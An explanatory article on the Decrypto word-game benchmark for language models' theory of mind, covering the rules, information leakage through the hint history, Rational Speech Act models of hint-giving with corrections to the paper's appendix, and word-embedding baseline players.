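# Decrypto as a test of whether language models can inform a teammate without informing an eavesdropper

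## The game and how it was turned into a test

Decrypto is a word game for three to eight players that Thomas Dagenais-Lespérance designed and Le Scorpion Masqué published in 2018. Two rival teams each hold four secret words, and in every round one member of each team gives hints to a three-digit code that points to those words. Both teams hear the hints, so a good hint has to make sense to the hint-giver's team but mean little to the other.

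Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) turned the game into a benchmark, or standard test, for large language models in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*. The three worked at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR and at the University of Oxford. They posted the paper on 25 June 2025 and presented it as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wanted to know how well a model can reason about what other players know, which in this game means informing a teammate without informing an eavesdropper who reads the same words.

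### Rules and roles

In the benchmark, an Encoder and a Decoder play as a team against a lone Interceptor. Lupu and colleagues call these players Alice, Bob and Eve, after the stock characters of cryptography. Before the game starts, the program draws four keywords at random, numbers them 1 to 4 and shows them only to the Encoder and the Decoder. The keywords stay the same for the whole game.

Each turn, the Encoder receives a new code of three different digits from 1 to 4 in a particular order, such as 2-3-4. Each digit refers to a keyword. The Encoder writes three hints, one for each digit, in the order of the code. The Decoder and the Interceptor read the hints and guess the code independently. The program then reveals the code and both guesses to everyone, and adds each hint to a public list, called the hint history, under the digit it stood for. The keywords never become public.

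| Player | Knows the keywords | Knows the code before the guesses | Sees this turn's hints | Sees past hints and codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | yes | yes | writes them | yes |
| Decoder | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Interceptor | no | no | yes | yes |

The Decoder and the Interceptor have the same job, but only the Decoder knows the four words. A wrong guess by the Decoder counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by the Interceptor counts as an intercept. The Interceptor wins after two miscommunications or two intercepts, and the Encoder and Decoder win if they get through eight turns. Miscommunications and intercepts are counted separately, so one of each does not end the game.

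Hints must be real words, including proper nouns, and must refer to the keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound. For example, "rhymes with crane" is not a legal hint for "plane". Hints must also rest on public knowledge, including culture, technical matters and recent news. The prompt that explains the game to the models adds a limit of one or two words per hint.

The benchmark most resembles the three-player variant in the rulebook of the board game, Scorpion Masqué's *Decrypto* (2019), in which a lone Interceptor also faces a team of two. The variant differs in that it lasts at most five rounds and a miscommunication gives the Interceptor the same token as an intercept, so the team loses after one of each. The board game also bars interception in the first round, when the opponents have no information to work from, and returns used codes to the deck. In the benchmark, the Interceptor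 guesses from the first turn, and no code repeats within a game. The board game forbids a player to give the same hint twice, but the benchmark's basic prompt contains no such ban. In one game that Lupu and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, gave the hint "night" for the same keyword three times.

### One turn, and a puzzle

In the paper's opening example, the keywords are star (1), jazz (2), thunder (3) and plane (4), and the game is in its third turn. The first two codes were 1-4-2 and 3-1-4. From those turns the Interceptor knows that "sun" and "fame" were hints for digit 1, "tempo" for digit 2, "lightning" for digit 3, and "wing" and "turbulence" for digit 4. The new code is 2-3-4, and the Encoder gives the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".

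A bass is an instrument in a jazz band, Zeus is the god of thunder, and planes take off, so the Decoder easily answers 2-3-4. The Interceptor has to work from the history alone. "Zeus" goes well with "lightning", and "takeoff" with "wing" and "turbulence", so the last two digits must be 3 and 4. That leaves 1 or 2 for "bass", and the Interceptor wrongly picks 1, answering 1-3-4. A sharper Interceptor would have matched "bass" with "tempo", an earlier hint for digit 2 that also suggests music. After the reveal, both words are listed under digit 2, so the next musical hint will be much easier to intercept.

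Lupu and colleagues then asked their readers to work out the code for a new turn with the same keywords, in which the hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC".

The code is 4-1-3. "Two" points to "plane" because a plane in geometry has two dimensions. "Clone" points to "star" because users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, can both star and clone a project. A reader who has never used GitHub may instead think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. "AC/DC" points to "thunder" because the rock band's song "Thunderstruck" begins with that word chanted repeatedly.

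The first two hints give an Interceptor almost no information. Every earlier hint for digit 4 came from aviation, which has no link to "two", and "clone" has just as little to do with the earlier hints for its digit, "sun" and "fame". "AC/DC" is riskier because it also refers to two kinds of electric current, and the earlier hints for digit 3 include "lightning" and "Zeus". But a rock band fits digit 2's "tempo" and "bass" just as well, so an Interceptor could easily guess digit 2.

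All three hints depend on what the Decoder knows. They were chosen for readers who were expected to know some mathematics, some programming and a little about hard rock. The same hints would cause a miscommunication if the Decoder had none of this knowledge.

### How the hint history leaks

There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes. On the first turn, the Interceptor has three hints but doesn't know what any digit stands for, so all codes are equally likely and even a clever Interceptor guesses correctly only 1 time in 24, or about 4%. From a hint such as "lightning", the Interceptor may infer that one of the keywords has to do with storms, but not whether that keyword is number 1 or number 4.

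From the second turn on, the Interceptor can compare new hints with the record of earlier turns. If the Interceptor can place one hint with certainty, three digits remain for the other two positions, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 possible codes and a 1 in 6 chance of guessing the right one. If two hints are certain, only 2 codes remain and the chance is 1 in 2, as with "bass", where the choice was between 1-3-4 and 2-3-4.

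The record of hints also builds up quickly. Each code uses three of the four digits, so at least two of the digits in the second code already have a public hint. Before the eighth turn, 21 hints are public, about five for every keyword. The ban on repeated codes helps the Interceptor a little more, leaving only 17 possible codes by the eighth turn.

An Interceptor that ignored the hints and guessed among the codes not yet used would miss on all eight turns of a full-length game with probability 23/24 × 22/23 × … × 16/17, or two thirds. It would therefore score at least one intercept in a third of full-length games, and would get the two it needs to win in about 1 game in 18. An Interceptor that does much better than this is getting information from the hints.

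A hint that resembles no earlier hint also carries some information, because it may belong to a keyword that has no hints yet. In the sample game that Scorpion Masqué prints, one team has so far hinted "horror movie" for keyword 1, "insect" for keyword 2 and "Mexico" for keyword 4. In the second round, its hint-giver writes "odonata". The rivals don't know the word, so they assign it to keyword 3. It belongs to keyword 2, because Odonata is the insect order that includes dragonflies. The hint-giver's teammates don't know the word either and also guess wrong, so the team avoids an interception but still takes a penalty for miscommunication.

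An Encoder should hint at a keyword in a new way each time, but in a way the Decoder will still recognise. "Two" does this for "plane" after three hints about flying. Lupu and colleagues formalise this balance as a problem of probabilistic inference about a speaker's meaning.

### Why a game, and why this one

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child taking the test then has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "on the table" has distinguished what Sally believes from where the sandwich is.

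Most tests of theory of mind in language models retell this story in some form, and Hu and colleagues give several reasons to distrust them. A model may have seen the test items in training. Children usually watched the scene acted out with dolls, and putting it into text changes the test because readers assume that a writer mentions each detail for a reason. Harder variants also require skills that have little to do with understanding other minds. In one, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a transparent bag of popcorn. Models that had passed the ordinary version still answered that she would believe the label. They may not have understood belief, or they may have failed to infer that she could see the popcorn. Human participants also do worse on such variants, though not as badly as the models.

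Another worry is that a model may correctly predict what another player will do but fail to use the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, predicted that move correctly in 92% of rounds. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, it scored 0.86 points per round less than the best possible play, while random choice would have scored 1 point less. If it had acted on its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.12. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a gap between knowing and doing. A question about where Sally will look can't reveal this gap, because the model never has to act on its answer.

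In Decrypto, an Encoder that understands what the Interceptor can infer but gives obvious hints anyway loses the game. The Interceptor has to guess the Encoder's meaning without seeing the keywords. The Decoder also benefits from considering what the Interceptor would think, because the Encoder may intend a meaning that the Interceptor would miss. Players can also exploit what a particular opponent does not know. Lupu and colleagues give the example of a newer model that hints at "plane" with the name of a politician who has been in the news, when the Interceptor is an older model whose training data end before that news.

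The test was also designed to be easy in every other respect, because a model that fails at a complicated task may have failed at any part of it, and language models have known weaknesses. The game involves no arithmetic, symbolic or spatial reasoning, or software tools, and it does not depend on how a model splits words into pieces. Players don't have to remember who moved which object where. The rules take up around 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each turn's instructions fewer than 300, which is short for these systems. If a model gives its answer in the wrong format, the program asks again, up to ten times. The board game already consists of words, so no physical scene had to be translated into text.

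This works fairly well, though not perfectly. Lupu and colleagues report that even Llama 3.1-8B understood the rules. But in one game they print, the same model, playing as Interceptor, correctly matched the hints "desk", "research" and "haunt" to digits 4, 2 and 1, then answered 1-2-4. It had listed the digits in the order of the keywords instead of the hints. That counts as a failed interception, but the mistake has nothing to do with understanding other players. For small models at least, some errors will be clerical ones like this.

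A good score would also be limited evidence of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers use the term in more than one sense. Some mean that a model gives the answers a person would give, and others mean that it reaches them by the same sort of computation. Decrypto scores behaviour, so it tests for theory of mind in the first sense. Lupu and colleagues themselves warn against treating success in the game as theory of mind in general, because the game does not test, for example, whether a model can recognise emotions or infer intentions.

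In June 2025, the abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* called Decrypto, to its creators' knowledge, the first platform for designing interactive experiments on theory of mind. The later abstract, for the ICML poster, makes the more precise claim that Decrypto is the first platform to isolate the evaluation of theory of mind in an interactive setting. This claim is easier to defend because Riemer and colleagues had already tested models in repeated games.

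### What the benchmark counts

Instead of the win rate, Lupu and colleagues report intercepts, miscommunications and the average length of a game in turns. The Interceptor won most matches between the models they tested, so nearly every team's win rate was too close to zero to distinguish one team from another.

Many intercepts mean that the hints were too obvious, and many miscommunications mean that they were too obscure for the Decoder. Game length reflects both problems. It ranges from 2 turns, the fewest in which a team can collect two tokens of the same kind, to 8. A team that loses on the seventh turn has played better than one that loses on the third, and game length records this difference. It doesn't show why a game ended, so it needs to be read alongside the other two figures. It also depends partly on the Interceptor, since a game can run long because the hints were skilful or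 because the Interceptor was poor.

A result therefore only makes sense together with the full line-up, and Lupu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of match. In competition, one model plays both Encoder and Decoder, and another plays Interceptor. In ad-hoc coordination, the Interceptor stays fixed, while the Encoder and Decoder are different models, or a model and a person, who have not played together before. With *n* models there are *n*³ ways to fill the three roles, so testing every combination soon requires a lot of compute.

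One advantage of depending on opponents is that the game gets harder as the Interceptor improves, whereas a fixed list of questions becomes useless once models can answer all of them. Memorised answers are also of little use, because the benchmark draws its keywords from a list of 680, compared with 440 in the board game, which gives about 8.8 billion different sets of four. Researchers can also supply their own keywords. However, a developer could still train a model on the game itself.

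That possibility is why Lupu and colleagues distinguish between generalist and specialist agents. A generalist is a general-purpose model with no extra training and no prompt beyond the standard one. Its results are evidence about whether ordinary language models can do this sort of reasoning. A specialist is any agent built, trained or prompted for the game, such as a rule-based program, a model trained by playing Decrypto, or a general model with carefully written strategic advice. Lupu and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the environment for a generalist and as part of the player for a specialist, and they ask anyone who reports a record to state which kind of agent achieved it.

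For generalists this makes the standard prompt important. The Encoder's instructions include a worked example with the keywords "hat", "fire" and "answer", and the sample hints are "cap", "flame" and "solve". These are near-synonyms, which a good Encoder should avoid after the first turn or so, and a language model that follows the example closely will be easy to intercept. In a test of 625 prompt combinations on Llama 3.1-8B and the larger Llama 3.1-70B, with three runs of 32 games for each, average game length depended far more on model size than on the prompt. This makes it unlikely that wording alone explains weak play by those two models, but it doesn't show how other models respond to the example.

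Specialists have an easier task in some ways because they can adapt to the game in advance, but they may adapt too closely to one partner and then fail with another. Some newer methods are hard to classify as specialist or generalist. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a technique that gives a language model extra numerical inputs meant to help it coordinate with others, and reports tests in Decrypto, the kitchen game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and negotiation. In Decrypto's Decoder and Interceptor roles, the technique improved the win rate significantly in seven of ten comparisons with other methods. The technique is not specific to Decrypto, but a model with these extra inputs is no longer being used as released, so its results should be listed separately from those of generalists.

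## What probability theory says about good play

In an appendix to the June 2025 version of their paper, Lupu and colleagues use the Rational Speech Act framework (RSA), a family of mathematical models of how people choose and interpret words, to work out what makes a hint good. They combine the Encoder's two aims, being understood and not being intercepted, in one formula. They also use RSA to derive their main theoretical result, that the Decoder has to reason about what the Encoder believes about the Interceptor. The derivation contains several mistakes, but a weaker form of the result still holds.

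### A speaker and a listener who reason about each other

RSA is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative and work backwards from the words to the purpose. His maxims (be truthful, be relevant and so on) roughly predict the direction of a listener's inference, but not its strength. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned the idea into a model that makes numerical predictions.

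Goodman and Frank's later review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), illustrates this with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. A speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and says the first. That sentence is true of two faces, but people tend to take it to mean the face with glasses only.

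RSA reproduces this inference in three steps. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words mean. This listener gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2 on hearing "glasses", but is certain which face is meant on hearing "hat".

The speaker at the next level prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right face. For the face with both items, "hat" would do so with probability 1 and "glasses" with probability 1/2, so a speaker who chooses in proportion to these probabilities says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. For the face with only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses" because it is the only true option.

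In the last step, a pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker. A speaker who means the glasses-only face is three times as likely to say "glasses" as one who means the other face (probability 1 versus 1/3), so the pragmatic listener gives the glasses-only face a probability of 75%.

In symbols, the speaker's rule is

P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α U(u, w)), with U(u, w) = log P_Lit(w | u).

Here u is the utterance, w is the state of the world the speaker wants to convey, and P_Lit(w | u) is the probability the literal listener gives w after hearing u. U is the speaker's utility, or how much the speaker gains from the utterance. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each value must be divided by the sum over all the utterances the speaker could have chosen to give a probability. The parameter α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. At 0 the choice is random, at 1 it follows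 the proportions in the example, and at very high values the speaker always picks the best one. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) P(w), where P(w) is how likely w was before anyone spoke.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Each saw three objects that varied in two of three features (colour, shape and texture). One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and the model's predictions correlated with their bets at 0.98. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured how much each object stood out. Frank and Goodman combined these bets with the model of the speaker, and the resulting predictions correlated at 0.99 with the bets of a third group, who had heard a real word.

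These correlations are less decisive than they look, because a literal listener often makes nearly the same predictions. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses a display with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If all three objects stand out equally, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a 50% chance, and a pragmatic listener with α = 1 gives it 60%. Later experiments that compared RSA with a literal listener found only modest evidence that people reason about the speaker in such one-off online games. This matters little for Decrypto, because the appendix uses RSA to describe how good players should play, whether or not people play that way by instinct.

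Researchers usually adapt the framework by changing what the speaker wants or is allowed to say. Goodman and Frank mention speakers who avoid long words and speakers who want to be kind. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which applies RSA to language models, replaces literal truth in the speaker's utility with what the norms of assertion permit. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey, mentions models in which the parties' aims conflict. In Decrypto, the speaker's aims conflict with those of a second listener, the Interceptor.

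### Adding an eavesdropper

In the appendix, the meaning m is the code, or equivalently the three keywords it points to, and the utterance u is the set of three hints. All codes that have not yet appeared in the game are equally likely. The literal listener knows the keywords and divides the probability equally among the codes that fit the hints, giving the rest zero. In an example from Lupu and colleagues, the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". The hints fit both 1-3-4, because nuclear fusion powers stars, and 2-3-4, because jazz fusion is a style of music. If no other code fits, P_Lit is 1/2 for each.

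The Encoder chooses hints by the speaker's rule, with λ in place of α:

P_Alice(u | m) ∝ exp(λ U(u, m)),

U(u, m) = β log P_Lit(m | u) + ε log(1 − P_Eve(m | u)).

The subscripts Alice, Bob and Eve stand for the Encoder, Decoder and Interceptor. P_Eve(m | u) is the probability that the Interceptor guesses the code from these hints, so 1 − P_Eve(m | u) is the probability that the Interceptor fails to guess it. The weights β and ε run from 0 to 1 and measure how much a miscommunication and an intercept, respectively, would matter on this turn. On the eighth turn, for example, a first intercept can no longer make the team lose, so ε is 0.

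The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. With ε = 1, a 10% risk of interception lowers the Encoder's utility by about 0.11, a 50% risk by 0.69 and an 80% risk by 1.61. With β = 1, a hint so ambiguous that the literal listener has only a 50% chance of understanding it also lowers utility by 0.69. A hint that the Interceptor is sure to intercept has a utility of minus infinity, so this Encoder would never give it unless ε were 0.

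The appendix derives this formula through a line with a sign error. It defines utility as log P_Lit minus a cost, then gives the cost as ε log(1 − P_Eve), which is never positive. Subtracting it would reward the Encoder for being intercepted, so a hint with an 80% risk would gain 1.61. The cost should be −ε log(1 − P_Eve). The error may come from mixing two conventions, because Frank and Goodman subtract the cost in 2012 and Goodman and Frank add it in their 2016 review. The utility formula itself has the right sign, so the error doesn't affect anything later in the appendix.

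The model is also limited because its Encoder plans for a literal listener, while the actual Decoder can infer more than a hint's literal meaning. RSA makes this simplification to stop the players from reasoning about each other forever. As a result, the Encoder undervalues ambiguous hints that a clever teammate could resolve.

### What the Decoder has to work out

The Decoder asks which code would have led this Encoder to choose these hints. Lupu and colleagues arrive at

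P_Bob(m | u) ∝ (1/|M|) × P_Lit(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε),

where |M| is the number of codes still unused. The first factor is the same for every code and drops out. The second measures how well the hints fit the code. The third is the one that makes Decrypto unusual, since it depends on a player who is not part of the conversation.

To illustrate the third factor with invented numbers, suppose "fusion" fits star and jazz equally well and the other two hints are clear. An earlier hint for star was "sun", which the Interceptor is likely to connect with "fusion". It therefore guesses the star code, 1-3-4, with probability 0.8 and the jazz code, 2-3-4, with probability 0.1. With λ, β and ε equal to 1, the two values of P_Lit cancel. That leaves 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for star and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for jazz, so the Decoder should choose jazz with a confidence of 0.9/1.1, or about 82%.

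If the keyword had been star, a careful Encoder would have avoided "fusion" as too risky. The Encoder gave that hint, so the keyword is probably jazz. This inference requires the Decoder to represent what the Encoder thinks the Interceptor will think. If the Encoder had misjudged the Interceptor and believed "fusion" was equally safe for both keywords, the Decoder would have no reason to prefer either.

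The Decoder's confidence in jazz also depends on how carefully the Encoder plays. It rises to about 99% at λ = 3 and falls to 50% at λ = 0, where the Encoder chooses at random and its choice carries no information. It is also 50% if the Encoder gives no weight to interception (ε = 0). People seem to make similar adjustments. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* describes two experiments in which listeners' interpretation of ambiguous messages depended on how well they thought the speaker could reason.

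The Decoder needs to model the Encoder's model of the Interceptor when the hints are ambiguous and the possible codes differ in how exposed they are. Good Encoders will often produce such turns, because avoiding obvious associations leads to hints with looser links to their keywords. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the Decoder needs this nested reasoning whenever ε is above zero, which is too strong. If only one code fits the hints, P_Lit is zero for all the others and the Decoder can ignore the Interceptor. On the first turn, an Interceptor who guesses at random is equally likely to pick any code, so the third factor is the same for all of them.

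It isn't clear how many people reason this deeply. Goodman and Frank report several experiments in which participants did no better than chance when a problem required more levels of reasoning than the basic model contains. In a more complex task, about 15% of participants showed signs of reasoning more deeply. The "fusion" inference has as many levels as the basic model, in which a listener thinks about a speaker who is thinking about a listener. The difference is that the innermost listener is an opponent who has different information.

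A model may also fail at such a task because of weak logical reasoning rather than weak theory of mind. Mayn's dissertation on individual differences in this kind of reasoning found that both abilities predicted people's performance in a reference game based on RSA, while working memory capacity did not. A Decoder that gets "fusion" wrong may understand what the other players know but be unable to reason from that to the right answer.

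### A missing denominator

The Decoder's formula leaves something out. The Encoder's probabilities for a given code have to add up to 1, so each must be divided by a total over all the hints the Encoder might have given for that code:

Z(m) = Σ exp(λ U(u′, m)), summed over every possible set of hints u′.

This total, Z(m), differs from code to code, and the Decoder is comparing codes, so the appendix is wrong to absorb it into the ∝ sign. The correct formula divides the expression for each code by that code's Z(m). Frank and Goodman's 2012 model keeps this denominator.

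Without it, the inference in the three-faces example disappears. The literal listener gives each face with glasses a probability of 1/2, and if the pragmatic listener uses only those scores, the result is still 50–50. The probability of the face without a hat rises to 75% only because the speaker had a better option, "hat", for the other face and no other option for this one.

In Decrypto the omission can reverse the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Encoder has exactly one alternative set of hints for each code, and that the Decoder would certainly understand either alternative. The alternative for jazz has a 10% risk of interception, and the one for star has a 90% risk. For jazz, "fusion" scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 against 0.9 for the alternative, so the Encoder would choose it one time in three. For star, "fusion" scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the alternative also scores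 0.1, so the Encoder would choose it half the time. The Decoder should now favour star by 60% to 40%, because the Encoder had a much better hint than "fusion" for jazz but nothing better for star, even though "fusion" was risky there.

The 82% in the earlier example is therefore correct only if Z(m) is the same for both codes. If anything, this strengthens the general point about nested reasoning, because Z(m) contains the Interceptor's probability for every alternative hint. To calculate this correctly, a Decoder needs to know how the Encoder rates every hint it could have given.

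No player can consider every set of hints the Encoder could have given, since a vocabulary of only 5,000 words allows 125 billion ordered sets of three. A Stanford course handout lists the need to reason about all possible utterances among the limitations of RSA, along with the need to specify by hand which words fit which meanings. A human Decoder presumably thinks of two or three obvious alternatives and asks why the Encoder avoided them.

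### How well must the Encoder know the Interceptor?

In the appendix, Lupu and colleagues next consider an Encoder who misjudges the Interceptor. To isolate this problem, they assume that the Decoder will understand every hint under consideration, or that a miscommunication would not matter, so only the risk of interception is left. They then state that the Encoder maximizes its expected utility only if it estimates the Interceptor's probabilities exactly right for every possible hint.

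That is false for any finite λ, as a small example shows. The Encoder has two options, and the code escapes with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second. With λ = 1, the Encoder chooses each option with probability proportional to its estimated chance of escape. The table gives the results for four beliefs.

| Encoder's estimates (true values 0.9 and 0.5) | Chooses the safer hint | Chance of an intercept | Expected utility |
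|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5: exact | 64% | 24% | −0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.1: second hint underrated | 90% | 14% | −0.16 |
| 0.7 and 0.7: no difference seen | 50% | 30% | −0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.9: wrong order | 36% | 36% | −0.48 |

The Encoder that is far too pessimistic about the second hint does better than the one that judges it accurately. An Encoder with λ = 1 often picks the worse option even when it knows which is worse, and exaggerating the difference between the options makes that mistake rarer.

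Lupu and colleagues overlook a term in their proof. They conclude that an exact model is best because it reduces one part of the expected utility to zero. This part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the Encoder's choices are from those of an Encoder with an exact model. But the utility is also lowered by the entropy of the Encoder's choices, meaning how widely they are spread over different hints, and this too depends on the Encoder's beliefs. The exact model would produce the best choices if the Encoder were rewarded for variety as well as safety. Even then, the estimates would not have to be exact, since 0.45 and 0.25 lead to the same choices as 0.9 and 0.5.

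As λ grows, the Encoder settles on the hint it believes to be safest, so its risk of interception approaches the true risk of that hint. In the example, the two Encoders that rank the hints correctly end up with a 10% chance of being intercepted, and the one that ranks them in reverse ends up with 50%. An Encoder can therefore be very wrong about the Interceptor's exact probabilities and still play perfectly, provided that it can tell which hint is safest.

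This makes the theoretical requirement for language models weaker than the appendix suggests. A model that overestimates the Interceptor on every hint can still choose well, so predicting the Interceptor's guesses badly doesn't by itself prove that a model will give poor hints. Lupu and colleagues also note that misjudging the Interceptor can't fully explain their results, because the models often seemed to ignore interception entirely when choosing hints. Ignoring interception is equivalent to setting ε to zero in the formula.

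None of these mistakes affects the benchmark's scores, which are counts of what happened in games. The abstract and lay summary for ICML 2026 do not discuss the derivation, so it is unclear from them whether the conference version corrects it.

### Hints that outlast their turn

The appendix treats a game as up to eight separate problems, one per turn. Its formula includes the risk of interception on the current turn but not what the hint adds to the public history for later turns.

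The formula leaves out what a hint reveals for later turns. On the first turn the Interceptor can only guess, so the interception term is the same for every hint. "Aviation" and "two" therefore score equally as hints for "plane", provided that the Decoder understands both, and "aviation" would score higher if "two" were slightly more ambiguous. An experienced player would see a large difference between them, because "aviation" reveals the subject of the keyword for the rest of the game and makes later hints such as "wing" or "pilot" easy to intercept, while "two" reveals almost nothing.

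The weights β and ε do not solve the problem because they apply equally to every hint on a given turn, although they can reflect how many more intercepts and miscommunications the team can have without losing. A fuller model would add to each hint's utility the team's prospects for the rest of the game once that hint is public. It would have to consider every code that might come up, the hints the Encoder might give for each, and how the Interceptor would interpret them.

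Researchers who model longer conversations usually have to simplify something else. According to *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, they may give up higher-order theory of mind, which Lupu and colleagues wanted their formula to capture. Treating turns separately is reasonable for showing why nested reasoning matters, but it makes the formula a poor guide to strategy, especially in the early turns.

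### Players who don't share a vocabulary

In the analysis so far, the Encoder and Decoder agree on which hints fit which keywords. But a Decoder who has never heard of nuclear fusion will see no link between "fusion" and "star". Lupu and colleagues write that, in their experience of the game, such differences in knowledge often cause miscommunications.

In basic RSA, if the literal listener sees no link between a clue and a keyword, better reasoning about the Encoder can't supply one. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends the framework to figurative language, proves that basic RSA's pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any meaning the literal listener has ruled out. The yes-or-no notion of fit also ignores how strongly a clue suggests a keyword. "Zeus" suggests thunder far more strongly than it suggests a star, even if someone could defend both.

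One remedy is to make the Decoder uncertain about the Encoder. In the extension known as uncertain RSA, the Decoder considers several possible speakers s, each with a probability P(s), and averages over them:

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ P(m) × Σ P(s) P_s(u | m), summed over the possible speakers s.

Suppose the Decoder thinks the Encoder is equally likely to be a physicist or a musician. A physicist would give the hint "fusion" with probability 0.2 whether the keyword was star or jazz. A musician would give it with probability 0.2 for jazz and never for star. The average probability of the hint is therefore 0.1 for star and 0.2 for jazz, so the Decoder should favour jazz by two to one. If the Encoder is in fact a physicist who meant star, the team miscommunicates even though the Decoder reasoned correctly from what it knew.

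Lupu and colleagues see this as a way to study communication between cultures. Based on the formula, they expect more miscommunications when the Encoder draws on a background that the Decoder considers unlikely, but they did not test this.

A listener may also be uncertain about what words mean. Goodman and Frank describe versions of uncertain RSA in which the listener infers a word's meaning and the speaker's intention at the same time. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) models language learners who assume that they and their partners each know only an approximation of a common vocabulary. A Decoder of this kind who met "odonata" for the first time could consider which of the four keywords was likely to have an obscure technical term connected with it, instead of ruling them all out, and "insect" would be a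 good guess.

The formula also shows why it helps to exploit a gap in the Interceptor's knowledge, for example by using the name of a politician in recent news as a hint. Under the formula, a good hint needs only a high P_Lit and a low P_Eve. A word that the Decoder knows and the Interceptor doesn't meets both conditions, as long as the other hints don't give the code away.

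## What simple word-association programs show

Lupu and colleagues built two computer players that choose and interpret hints by word association alone. One uses GloVe and the other uses Word2Vec. Both are word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. In their June 2025 abstract, Lupu and colleagues report that language models play worse than humans and these two programs, which they call "simple word-embedding baselines".

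### How close two words are

Embeddings come from statistics on large amounts of text. *Cooperation and Codenames* (Kim, Ruzmaykin and colleagues, 2019) explains Word2Vec with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped". The method trains a small neural network either to predict "brown" from the words around it or to predict those words from "brown". The network's weights become the embeddings. GloVe counts how often words occur near each other and fits the embeddings to the logarithms of those counts. For example, "solid" occurs near "ice" far more often than near "steam", and the reverse is true of "gas".

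The GloVe version in Decrypto covers 2.2 million words from a large collection of web pages, and the Word2Vec version was trained on Google News articles. Their word associations partly overlap.

Both programs compare words by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. If two words had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum would be 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings usually have a hundred or more numbers per word, but the calculation is the same.

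### How the programs play each role

The Encoder takes its hints from a list of 5,696 common nouns, all of which appear in both embeddings. For each digit in the code, it finds the K nouns most similar to the keyword, where the researchers set K in advance. It discards any noun closer to one of the other three keywords, and any it has already used in the game. Then it picks one of the rest at random.

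The Decoder matches each hint to the most similar keyword. If both programs use the same embedding, the Decoder is always right, because the Encoder has already made the same comparison and rejected every word that would match the wrong keyword.

With a different embedding, the Decoder can guess the wrong code, and its method makes this more likely than necessary. It matches each of the three hints separately, so it can assign two of them to the same keyword and answer 2-2-4, even though no code repeats a digit.

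The Interceptor doesn't know the keywords, so it averages the embeddings of all past hints for each digit and compares the new hints with these averages. Suppose that the game with star, jazz, thunder and plane has reached its fourth turn and that the new hints are "storm", "pilot" and "melody". With invented similarities, the Interceptor's table might look like this:

| New hint | Digit 1: sun, fame | Digit 2: tempo, bass | Digit 3: lightning, Zeus | Digit 4: wing, turbulence, takeoff |
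|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| pilot | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| melody | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

"Storm" and "pilot" both fit digit 4 best, perhaps because storms cause turbulence. The Interceptor therefore looks for the three different digits with the highest total. Giving digit 4 to "storm" leaves "pilot" with 0.20 at best, for a total of 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.30. Giving digit 4 to "pilot" and digit 3 to "storm" yields 0.45 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.60, the highest of all 24 totals, so the Interceptor answers 3-4-2. This is an assignment problem. Large versions have fast solution methods, but with only 24 possibilities the program can try them all.

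Averaging works less well when a keyword has several meanings. "Sun" and "fame" are both good hints for "star", but their average lies between astronomy and celebrity and may not be very close to either.

None of these calculations accounts for what the Interceptor might infer. The Encoder uses the hint history only to avoid repeating a word, and its only protection against interception is the random choice among K words.

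### Near and distant hints

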